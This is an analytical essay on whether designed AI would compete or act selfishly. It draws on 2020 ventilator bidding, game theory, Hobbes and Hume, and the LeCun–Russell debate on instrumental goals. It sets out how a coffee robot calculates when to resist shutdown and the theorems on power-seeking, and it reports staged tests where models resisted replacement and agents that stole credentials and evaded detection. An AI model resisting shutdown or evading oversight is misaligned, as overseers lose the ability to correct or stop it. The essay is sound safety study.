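# Where selfish and competitive behaviour comes from, and whether AI would share it

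## The question and the terms it needs

Competition arises when two or more parties seek something that not all of them can have. Biologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about where it comes from. A common view is that people compete out of selfishness, each wanting more for himself. Some people conclude from this that an artificial intelligence (AI) built to serve human goals would not be selfish and so would have no reason to compete.

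People can compete without being selfish. In an epidemic, two hospitals might each have ten patients who will die without a ventilator, while a supplier has only ten ventilators left. The purchasing officers want nothing for themselves and bid on behalf of their patients. Each bid still raises the price for the other hospital, and patients die at the hospital that loses the auction.

Something close to this happened in the United States in the spring of 2020. Officials in Arkansas had arranged to buy 500 ventilators at $19,000 each. The next day they learned that a buyer representing New York was offering the vendor double the price, with cash upfront, for 10,000 machines, according to Nation News' *Bidding battle over ventilators* (2020). (Reuters could not verify that New York bought them.) Investigators from the US health department telephoned administrators at 323 hospitals in late March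 for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Experiences Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). Many said they were competing with other providers for limited supplies and that government coordination could help. Witte (2020), in *Hunt for medical supplies creates marketplace of desperation*, described states bidding against one another, against the federal government and sometimes against their own hospitals. Witte also reported that smaller ventilators that had sold for $11,000 to $14,000 went for $20,000 to $30,000.

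The real episode is a less clear example than the imagined one. Middlemen plainly profited from it, so at most the buyers were unselfish. The ventilator shortage was also partly a forecast. Arkansas already had 785 machines, most of them idle, and no hospital in the federal survey reported limiting ventilator use. Fear of running out was enough to start the bidding. KFF Health News' *White House Left States on Their Own to Buy Ventilators* recounts that Louisiana spread its orders over several vendors because its officials did not trust any one of them to deliver. This was prudent and not greedy, but it presumably made the machines look even scarcer to everyone else.

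### The argument and its rivals

The inference from human selfishness to harmless AI can be set out in four steps:

1. Human competition comes from selfish motives.
2. Evolution produced those motives.
3. An AI directed at human goals did not evolve, and it lacks those motives.
4. So such an AI would not compete selfishly.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker have each defended something like this argument. Its strength depends on how one reads premise 1. If the premise means only that selfish motives are one source of competition among several, hardly anyone would dispute it, but the conclusion does not follow, because removing one source leaves the others in place. The argument needs the stronger claim that without selfish motives there would be no competition, or none worth worrying about. Premise 3 also combines two claims, that an AI did not evolve and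 that it lacks selfish motives. The first supports the second only if evolution is the only process that can produce such motives.

According to premise 1, selfish and competitive behaviour comes from motives. Two other accounts conflict with this premise. On the scarcity account, parties compete when there is less of a resource than they together want or need, whatever they want it for. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume both gave scarcity a large part in explaining conflict. On the institutional account, behaviour depends on institutions. An institution is a set of enforced rules that determines what each party gains or loses by an action, and the same people with the same motives may queue under one set of rules and fight under another.

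The selection account is an objection to premise 3 and is largely compatible with the first two premises. Selection is a process in which some variants last or spread more than others because of their traits. Biological evolution is the best-known example, but AI systems also undergo selection when developers keep one version and scrap another, or when customers drop one product for its rival. A system with no biological ancestors may therefore still have been through a good deal of selection.

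These causes can act together, and in 2020 several did. Middlemen wanted money, machines were short, and the rules made both matter more. ProPublica's *In Desperation, New York State Pays Up to 15 Times* explains that laws against price gouging generally did not cover government purchases, and that the large distributors rationed supplies by each customer's past orders, although need would have been the better guide. Sherman (2020), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, noted that a trade group of device makers asked the federal emergency agency to take over procurement and allocation, in effect asking for a different institution.

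Selection had little time to work in a few weeks, but it would have mattered over a longer period. According to Witte, a physician who helped buy supplies for a Maryland hospital system said that some middlemen threatened to take their goods to another hospital when he asked basic questions. If that had gone on for years, hospitals with careful buyers would have run short of supplies, other hospitals would have copied the careless ones, and purchasing would have become more reckless without anyone becoming greedier.

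### Selfish motives, selfish behaviour and selfish traits

A selfish motive is a desire for one's own benefit for its own sake, with little or no regard for others. "For its own sake" means that the desire is ultimate rather than instrumental, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* draws. Someone who wants to walk to an espresso bar only because she wants an espresso has an instrumental desire to go there. Similarly, a student who agrees to befriend a lonely classmate solely because people will think badly of her if she refuses is acting kindly from a selfish motive. The definition mentions regard for others because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* points out, an ultimate desire for one's own welfare need not be selfish. A man who eats his own lunch, for example, is looking after himself without wronging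 anyone.

Selfish behaviour is conduct that benefits the actor, or those it acts for, at others' expense, whatever the motive. If New York's buyer did take the ventilators that Arkansas had arranged to buy, the buyer behaved selfishly in this sense, though quite possibly out of concern for patients in New York. Arkansas would have lost just as much whatever the buyer's motive, so the label fits even if it may seem harsh.

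In biology, a selfish trait is one that spreads because it helps its bearer reproduce at others' expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which call out when they see a predator and so draw attention to themselves. A monkey that stays silent is less likely to be attacked and still benefits from the others' calls. Biologists call the silence selfish because of its effect on numbers of offspring, whether or not the monkey intends anything. The word also applies to things without minds. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes in the same genome, sometimes harming the organism that carries them.

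Behaviour can be selfish in one of these senses but not in another. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out that natural selection might well give parents an ultimate desire for the welfare of their young. The desire is unselfish, though the behaviour it causes usually raises the parent's own reproductive success. So premise 2 cannot rest only on the fact that selection favours traits that help their bearers reproduce, because kindness to one's children is such a trait. Unselfish motives can also be unkind. Joseph Butler observed in 1726 that a vengeful person wants someone else to suffer, which is neither self-interest nor benevolence. People can also fight bitterly from a sense of duty.

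The same ambiguity affects the conclusion. If "compete selfishly" in step 4 means competing from a selfish motive, the conclusion follows from premise 3 almost by definition, and premises 1 and 2 are unnecessary. It would also be little reassurance to anyone the AI outbids. If the phrase means selfish behaviour, the conclusion is useful, but the two hospitals are already a counterexample to the reasoning behind it.

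### Whose goals are "human goals"?

An AI acts for a principal, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The phrase "directed at human goals" does not specify who the principal is. If software did the buying in the ventilator case, for example, the phrase would leave open whom it was buying for.

An AI system might serve one user, such as the head of an intensive care unit who tells it to find six ventilators for her ward. It would then compete with any other ward in the hospital whose doctor had given similar instructions. If it instead bought for the whole hospital, it would have no reason to set one ward against another, but it would have good reason to outbid the hospital across town. The boundary between those a buyer serves and those it competes with can fall in odd places, as it did when states ended up bidding against hospitals within their own borders.

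Or the system might serve humanity as a whole. Two such systems, one in each hospital, would have no quarrel over whose patients count. They would ask where the ten machines save the most lives. Scarcity would remain, and ten people would still go without, but the question would be one of allocation between patients and no longer a contest between buyers. (The systems might still disagree about the facts, or about how to weigh an old patient against a young one.)

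The argument in premises is most plausible when "human goals" means the goals of humanity. But companies mostly sell AI systems to particular users and organisations, whose goals are also human goals and often conflict. Anyone who defends the argument by appeal to humanity's goals and then applies it to a product that follows its customer's instructions is using "human goals" in two different senses.

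### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates than if all do. The standard two-party example is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which each of two suspects can shorten his own sentence by informing on the other. In the hospital version, each hospital can keep to an agreed price ("cooperate") or outbid the other ("defect"). The numbers in each cell show how many additional patients each hospital saves, with Hospital A's number first.

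| | Hospital B cooperates | Hospital B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Hospital A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A saves five patients by defecting and three by cooperating. If B defects, A saves one by defecting and none by cooperating. Defecting is better for A's patients whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both defect, the bidding uses up their budgets, and each saves one patient instead of the three they could have saved by both cooperating.

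The payoffs here are lives saved, and the officers who choose between the options gain nothing for themselves. In game theory, a payoff measures whatever the player is trying to achieve, and the dilemma requires only that each player tries to achieve something for its own side. It disappears if each hospital values the other's patients as much as its own. Both would then compare the total lives saved: six if both cooperate, five if one defects, and two if both defect. Cooperating would then save more lives whatever the other hospital does.

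Partial concern for the other hospital's patients may not be enough to produce cooperation. Suppose a hospital gives the other's patients a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Against a partner that cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so the hospital cooperates only if *w* exceeds two-thirds. Even a hospital that values the other's patients half as much as its own still defects on a cooperating partner.

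Rules can change the outcome without any change in concern. If a hospital that defects faced a penalty it valued at more than two lives, cooperating would be its better choice whatever the other hospital did, since 5 minus the penalty is below 3 and 1 minus the penalty is below 0. Repeating the game can also change the outcome. If a partner cooperates until the first betrayal and defects ever after, betraying it gains two lives at once and loses two in every later round, which is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below one half. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's previous move. It won a famous computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

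### What the AI terms mean

A language model is an AI system that developers train to continue text, and then usually train further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, a person or a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Using a reward in training does not show that the finished system wants anything. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or other software, without a person approving each step. A chatbot that suggests a price for ventilators is an agent in this sense only if it also places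 the bids.

### What theory, experiment and observation can establish

Theory can establish that a cause is sufficient under stated assumptions. The table above proves that two hospitals that care only for their own patients can end up harming each other's, and no survey of hospitals could disprove this. But the table does not show whether the hospitals in 2020 faced those payoffs, or how often anyone does.

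Experiments can change one possible cause while holding others steady. In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his associates asked students to read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet, then gave them a chance to spend time with her. The researchers told some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read objectively. They also led some to believe that a refusal would become known and others that it would stay secret. If fear of disapproval explained why empathy leads to helping, empathy should have made a difference only when others would know about a refusal. Empathy raised offers of help in both conditions, which counts against that particular selfish explanation.

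It does not rule out every selfish explanation. In another of Batson's experiments, students who felt for a woman receiving electric shocks mostly offered to take her place even when they were free to leave, so it seems they weren't just trying to escape an unpleasant sight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on these studies notes that a defender of the selfish explanation can reply that the students expected to keep thinking about her after they left. And when the researchers described the shocks as clearly painful, even the sympathetic students showed a self-interested pattern. Motives are hard to isolate in a laboratory, and people who help when it takes little sacrifice may not do so when it takes more.

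Observation can show that something happens at all, and it covers situations with the high stakes that laboratories lack. But causes tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the spring of 2020, the shortage, the profiteering and the lack of coordination came within weeks of each other, so we can't tell from the price of a ventilator how much each contributed. To separate their effects, researchers could compare places with similar shortages but different buying rules, or compare periods before and after the shortage eased under the same rules.

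## Would a designed mind lack selfish drives?

Premise 3 of the argument for harmless AI holds that a system directed at human goals did not evolve and lacks selfish motives. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador defended this claim in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and apply it in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which gave even the simplest organisms a survival instinct. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals dominate their group and so reproduce, which is why, according to Zador and LeCun, people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They argue that AI systems never went through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever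 goals people set.

Zador and LeCun compare male and female animals to argue that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close-knit groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Male orangutans also sometimes fight over females, but female orangutans do not seek dominance. The females are presumably about as intelligent as the males, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. Pinker makes the same point about people. In an essay for Human Progress, Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who shares his view, quotes him as saying that no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect. Pinker thinks people who expect AI to seize power are extrapolating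 from their own desire for it.

These comparisons support the claim about dominance better than the claim about survival. Every animal compared tries to stay alive, and Boudry himself remarks that women have an instinct for self-preservation and do not let others tamper with their goals. Zador and LeCun's only argument about survival is that selection produced the instinct and AI systems did not go through selection. That is a good reason to doubt that a machine will fear death, but a machine might still act to stay switched on for some other reason.

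### Instrumental goals

One such reason is that staying switched on helps with the task, which would make survival an instrumental goal and not an ultimate one. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) applies the idea to a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is shut down, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standard of success, and it will act to prevent it. It will also try to take other people's resources, because more resources help with almost any goal and its goal of playing chess gives no weight to the owners' loss.

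The philosopher Nick Bostrom anticipated much of Zador and LeCun's argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He warned against expecting human passions in a machine, which might not value its own survival as an end. But his instrumental convergence thesis adds that some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These goals include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked calling them "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no drive to file a tax return, but they file one because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want.

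Bostrom also made qualifications that later summaries often omit. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent may do better not to seek resources if it has no easy way to acquire them, or if it faces rivals of similar strength.

### The coffee robot as a decision

The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who put it to LeCun in a public Facebook thread in 2019, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot's best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred, a love of power or a survival instinct.

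Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the chance of a shutdown before delivery is 10%. The robot can rule out the shutdown at a cost *c*, which it counts in the same units. Its two options then have these expected values:

- Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- Prevent the shutdown: 1 − *c*

The robot resists shutdown whenever *c* is below 0.1. If the penalty for preventing shutdown is 0.03, resisting is worth 0.97 and the robot resists. If the penalty is 0.2, resisting is worth only 0.8 and the robot leaves the switch alone. In Russell's version there is no penalty, so any chance of shutdown is enough to make the robot resist.

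The value of *c* reflects only the effects that the objective has a term for. If disabling the person breaks his arm and the objective has no term for broken arms, the injury adds nothing to *c*. The robot then behaves selfishly on the coffee drinker's behalf, though it has no selfish motive.

A longer task also gives the robot more reason to resist shutdown. If it has a standing order for one coffee a day for a year, a 10% chance of permanent shutdown on the first morning is an expected loss of 36.5 of the 365 coffees. The robot will resist if resisting would lose it fewer coffees than that.

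A designer can change whether the robot resists by rewarding it for accepting a shutdown. If that reward is *a*, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 + 0.1*a*, and the robot resists only if *c* is below 0.1 × (1 − *a*).

| Reward for accepting shutdown | Value of leaving the switch alone | When the robot resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Cost below 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | Cost below 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | Never, if resisting costs anything at all |
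| 1.5 | 1.05 | Never, and it gains by causing a shutdown |

The last row shows the risk of setting the shutdown reward too high. A robot that earns 1.5 for a shutdown and 1 for a coffee does best to provoke its owner into switching it off, perhaps by spilling the coffee. To make the robot indifferent, the designer has to set the reward for accepting shutdown equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned. That amount is easy to work out for a single cup, but in open-ended work it changes as events unfold, and someone has to estimate it.

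### LeCun's answer to Russell

LeCun gave Russell five answers. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself. Only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. A competent designer would also keep a way to add new terms to the objective if the machine behaved badly in unforeseen ways. Even a very intelligent machine is still vulnerable to physical attack. And a second machine, built solely to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. He compared Russell's worry to the observation that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but gives no reason to expect that anyone will build cars that way.

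The answer about the delivered coffee works for a robot that stops after delivery. Bostrom had already described how an agent with a modest goal can fail to stop. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips might, after making them, go on acquiring resources to keep recounting them, as long as it had nothing better to do and lost nothing it cared about by checking. A small penalty for each further check would stop it, but the designer has to include one.

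Zador disputed Russell's claim that disabling the person was optimal. He argued that killing people is risky because they retaliate and might build robots to protect themselves, and that an all-powerful robot could use gentler methods, such as a force field around the off switch. Russell replied that disabling the person was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. In the calculation above, Russell had set *c* at zero, while Zador thought it would be large in reality. They can both be right, but Zador's point is less reassuring as machines become more capable, because retaliation then does them less harm.

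In his reply about brakes, LeCun conceded more than he acknowledged. *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues from AI's lack of a survival instinct, but in the reply he allowed that a badly specified objective could produce similar behaviour without the instinct, and he relied on designers to prevent this. Omohundro had said that the drives he described would appear *unless* someone counteracted them, so the two sides disagree mainly about how reliably designers will counteract them.

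LeCun also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones, and asked how else to explain why orangutans do not seek dominance. But orangutans live mostly alone and have few companions to dominate. An animal that acted only on calculated advantage might not seek dominance in those conditions either, so the example does not show that instrumental goals are weak.

Facebook, where LeCun worked, was the nearest thing to a test case in the exchange. He noted that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing a mistake and correcting it. The episode supports both readings, but it is little evidence of what would happen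 with a system that acts to prevent the correction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the argument, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not, given what failure could mean.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The coffee robot is a single example, and its designer could have rigged it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a general result using Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. Such a model lists the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards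 counting for less.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from that state onwards. They leave out the reward for the current state because the agent cannot affect it. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect an average reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

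As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the theorem, if the options available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, then the state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions give more power to the state with more options as give more power to the other state. A related result about behaviour is that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

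A small example shows why. A robot can either enter a state called Off and stay there forever, or go through a door and settle permanently in the kitchen or the garden. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these three final states. A robot that maximises its average reward over the long run chooses Off only when Off has the reward of 3, which happens in two of the six assignments, so it avoids shutdown in the other four. With nine rooms behind the door and ten different rewards, it would avoid shutdown in nine-tenths of the assignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that additional options can strengthen the tendency in this way. It suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for the video-game character Pac-Man to die at once.

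The proof is valid, but its assumptions are restrictive. It covers only environments with finitely many states, and only policies that are exactly optimal. Real systems learn imperfect policies, which Turner and colleagues left for later work. The theorem also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, while developers choose objectives deliberately. A designer who wants the robot to accept shutdown can pick one of the two arrangements with the 3 on Off. "Power" here means a range of options, which an agent can often widen without taking anything from anyone. The theorem therefore shows that a mind does not need human-like instincts to have a reason to avoid shutdown, but it does not show how often the objectives companies actually use will create such a reason.

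### Useful to have, rational to pursue

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to a different step, the inference that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help many people with their goals, but few of them try to become billionaires, because the attempt would probably fail and would take time they would rather spend on other things. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own intelligence, since either would delay the milk.

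Gallow then tests the convergence thesis on terms that favour it. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires, and asks whether a perfectly rational Sia facing *n* options would have a better than 1 in *n* chance of picking any particular one. He finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

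Gallow's bias towards later choices resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but he finds no such bias towards survival, probably in part because the two models treat shutdown differently. In Turner's simplest examples, shutdown is one state with one reward. Gallow attaches desires to whole ways the world could be, and the world can go on in many ways after Sia is gone, any of which she might want. But his model also assumes that how much Sia likes one outcome gives no information about how much she likes a similar one. Ordinary goals are different, since someone who wants milk by noon will be nearly as happy to get it at five past. A more realistic model might therefore restore some of the biases that Gallow failed to find, or remove some of those he found.

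Other philosophers have narrowed the thesis further. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, and that what helps one need not help the whole set. A coffee robot that also gives a weight of 0.2 to obeying its owner loses 0.2 by resisting him, twice the threshold in the example. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even the bias that Gallow grants to Bostrom, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is in an important sense a convergent goal, but proves that no suitable notion of power ranks every pair of options. Where options are unranked, knowing that agents tend to seek power does not help predict what an agent will do.

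### Can designers make goals conditional?

Boudry's objection concerns the word "goal". In his essay for Human Progress, and again in 2026, when Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied to a group of biologists and AI researchers, he contrasts two things that go by that name. Evolved creatures have lasting drives that hold across situations and include a deep impulse to stay alive. Designed systems have narrow targets that apply only in a given context. No chess program resists being unplugged when it is about to deliver checkmate, although it cannot checkmate anyone afterwards. Designers should keep goals conditional, Boudry argues, so that a system pursues its target "only while you are running and subject at all times to further instructions". They could add a clause that sets the system's reward to zero if it ever resists shutdown. (He makes an exception for systems that replicate without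 supervision, which is where his disagreement with the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks over natural selection comes in.)

The chess program's model of the world contains only the board and pieces, so it cannot consider preventing a shutdown. Its indifference therefore does not show what a system would do if it could foresee the shutdown and had some means of preventing it. Omohundro's chess robot was a system of that kind.

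The condition "only while you are running" is not enough by itself, because Russell's robot also earns its reward only while it is running, and it resists shutdown for that reason. For the condition to work, the objective must treat a shutdown as no loss, as in the row of the table where accepting shutdown earns 1. Boudry's zero-reward clause would also work in the simple example, because resisting would then be worth nothing and leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.9. But someone has to define resistance, and a robot can prevent its owner from switching it off without resisting anyone, for example by waiting until he has left the house before making the coffee.

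The theory of instrumental goals doesn't rule out what Boudry says designers should do, but whether training reliably produces such goals is an empirical question. His remark that a language model sits idle until someone asks it something fits chatbots better than agents. One reader of his later essay replied that agents now pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this span is growing quickly. Another pointed to a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents running on OpenAI's models, and called it functional self-preservation. The break-in is evidence that agents can work around barriers while pursuing a task. It is weaker evidence that they were protecting themselves for their own sake, since stealing credentials and evading detection would serve the task just as well.

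### Motives copied from human writing

Another reply to Zador and LeCun, which does not depend on instrumental reasoning, is that an AI might get selfish motives by copying humans. Premise 3 is secure only if evolution is the sole source of such motives. Bostrom noted in 2012 that a digital mind made directly from a human template, such as a detailed brain emulation, might inherit the original's motives. A language model is a much looser copy, but its training consists largely of predicting what people wrote, and people often write about ambition, revenge and the fear of death. They also write about kindness and sacrifice, so copying does not by itself make a model selfish on balance. Researchers have used economic games to measure the balance between selfishness and generosity in models.

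In staged tests, some language models have acted to prevent their own shutdown. Boudry considers this role-play, because language models are very good at continuing stories and will continue a corporate thriller if the scenario reads like one. He cites Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who compares this to a model writing romance when placed in a romance novel. Boudry also argues that a real deceiver must have something to gain, as a moth does from false wing markings that help its genes spread. In his view, a deployed model has no such stake and so only appears to deceive.

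This account of deception draws on biology and may exclude too much. A threatening email does the same damage whether its sender has a stake in the result or is only following a story's pattern. Boudry accepts the practical point and thinks the capacity for such role-play is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. The difference between role-play and a copied motive matters mainly for prediction, because a motive should persist when the model moves to a new setting, while role-play should depend on the story.

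Researchers could therefore look for the difference by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. They would also need to separate a copied wish to survive from the instrumental reasoning of the coffee robot. Suppose that a model resists a plan to replace it:

| Change to the scenario | Role-play predicts | A copied wish to survive predicts | Protecting the task predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the dramatic cues but keep the threat | Resistance fades | Resistance continues | Resistance continues |
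| Keep the cues but remove the threat | Scheming continues | Scheming fades | Scheming fades |
| Keep both, but guarantee that the replacement will finish the task equally well | Resistance continues | Resistance continues | Resistance fades |

The results would rarely be this clear, since a model may have some of each tendency and may behave differently when it recognises a test. The distinction also matters much less if developers train a model to play the same character in every setting and that character protects itself. The model will then protect itself in every setting, as it would if self-protection were its own motive.

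Zador and LeCun are probably right that a machine does not come with an evolved drive for survival or power. Russell's robot has no such drive either, but it still disables the person whenever doing so scores better on its objective. A goal-directed system's behaviour depends on which outcomes its objective penalises, what it has learned to imitate in training and what it would lose by resisting, none of which follows from the fact that it did not evolve.

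## How parties without selfish motives come into conflict

If designers solved the problems described in the last section, every AI system would do what its principal wants and accept shutdown. Two such systems could still clash if their principals wanted the same thing. Whether they would depends on what makes parties fight when neither is greedy, which philosophers disagreed about long before computers existed.

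### Hobbes, Rousseau and Hume

Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrel in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). The first is competition. If two men want the same thing and cannot both enjoy it, they become enemies. The second is distrust, which Hobbes called diffidence. A man with nobody to protect him does best to strike first, and to go on until no one is strong enough to threaten him. The third is glory, which makes people fight over a word, a smile or any other sign that someone undervalues them.

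Glory is a selfish motive, but competition requires only that two parties want something they cannot both have. Diffidence is harder to classify. Hobbes thought that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would "be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they could not survive long by defence alone, so they have to attack too. A few aggressors, or perhaps just the suspicion that they exist, can therefore make a peaceful majority aggressive. This account still depends partly on selfishness, since someone has to enjoy conquest or at least seem to. But the people who strike first out of fear need not share that motive, and may be protecting their families or their patients.

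Hobbes denied that he was accusing human nature. He pointed out that a man who locks his chests at night is just as suspicious of his own servants and children. Hobbes blamed conflict on the lack of a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe. His evidence included kings, who have no such power above them and so keep forts, garrisons and spies on their borders even in peacetime, "in the state and posture of gladiators", while their subjects work and trade in relative safety. The contrast suggests that the absence of a common power matters, though kings may also differ from their subjects in how much they want glory.

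About a century later, Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected that Hobbes had attributed vices produced by society to people in the state of nature. In Rousseau's account, a man living alone in the forest knows nothing of esteem or contempt, so he has no vanity to defend. He has no idea of property and does not think of revenge. He also feels pity, an aversion to seeing creatures like himself suffer, which Rousseau believed restrained people before there were laws.

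This is a good objection to glory as a natural cause of quarrel, but it largely doesn't apply to competition. Rousseau wrote that pity would stop a strong man from robbing a child or a frail old man if he could hope to find food elsewhere. He also explained fights between male animals by a shortage of females, or by the short season in which females accept a mate. So the peace he described in the forest depends on plenty as well as innocence. He offered this account as a hypothesis, and his argument doesn't show what his solitary man would do in a famine.

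David Hume argued in *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740) that people need rules of justice only because goods are scarce and human generosity is limited. He distinguished three kinds of goods. Nobody can take away our peace of mind, and someone who injures our bodies gains no use of them. But other people can take our possessions and use them undamaged, and there are never enough possessions to satisfy everyone. If nature supplied everything, or if everyone cared for everyone else as much as for himself, the rules would have no use. Nobody claims air as property, for example, and married couples and close friends often hold things in common.

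Hume did not think people were especially selfish. He observed that most heads of families spend the larger part of their money on their wives and children and keep the smallest part for themselves. But he thought this generosity was "almost as contrary" to large societies "as the most narrow selfishness". A father who wants the last field for his children will clash with another father who wants it for his. These fathers are an exception to Premise 1 of the argument for harmless AI, which traces competition to selfish motives, because they compete even though each would go hungry for his children.

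Hume's remedy was a convention by which people leave one another in possession of what they already have. People can keep it without changing their motives, because it serves their families better than perpetual disorder would. But the convention doesn't settle who should get something new. When ventilators were scarce in 2020, hardly anyone stole one. Property rules led hospitals to bid for ventilators when they might otherwise have fought over them. That was a great improvement, but a hospital that was outbid still didn't get the ventilator.

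### Why fighting is a puzzle

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three levels in *Man, the State, and War* (1959). The first is the individual, with explanations such as human aggression or ambition. The second is the state, since some kinds of government may be more warlike than others. The third is the system of states, in which no authority stands above governments to enforce the law, a condition political scientists call anarchy. Waltz summed up this third level by writing that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Premise 1 belongs to the first level, and Hobbes's remark about kings to the third.

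That sentence explains why war is possible, but not why anyone chooses it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops the two sides from agreeing in advance on the outcome the war would have produced, since both should prefer that to the losses of fighting.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 whoever wins.

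- Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A.
- Fighting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B.

A should accept any share above 50, and B should accept any share above 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 therefore leaves both better off than a war. The width of this range, 20, equals the amount the two would have wasted by fighting. Fearon proved that some such range exists whenever fighting wastes something of value, the prize is divisible, there is a true probability of victory, and neither side prefers a gamble to receiving its average value for certain.

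This arithmetic is the same whatever A's reason for wanting a larger share. A and B could be two charities, one for blind children and the other for deaf children, disputing a legacy under a badly drafted will. As Fearon notes, economists use much the same analysis to explain why some lawsuits go to trial when the parties could have settled.

Unselfish devotion can make agreement harder. In Fearon's model, each side measures the cost of fighting against the value it puts on the prize. If both charities came to value the legacy twice as much, the same legal fees would count as 5 for each of them instead of 10. The suit would then be worth 55 to A and 35 to B, and the range of settlements both would accept would shrink from 20 to 10.

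### Three ways to lose the bargain

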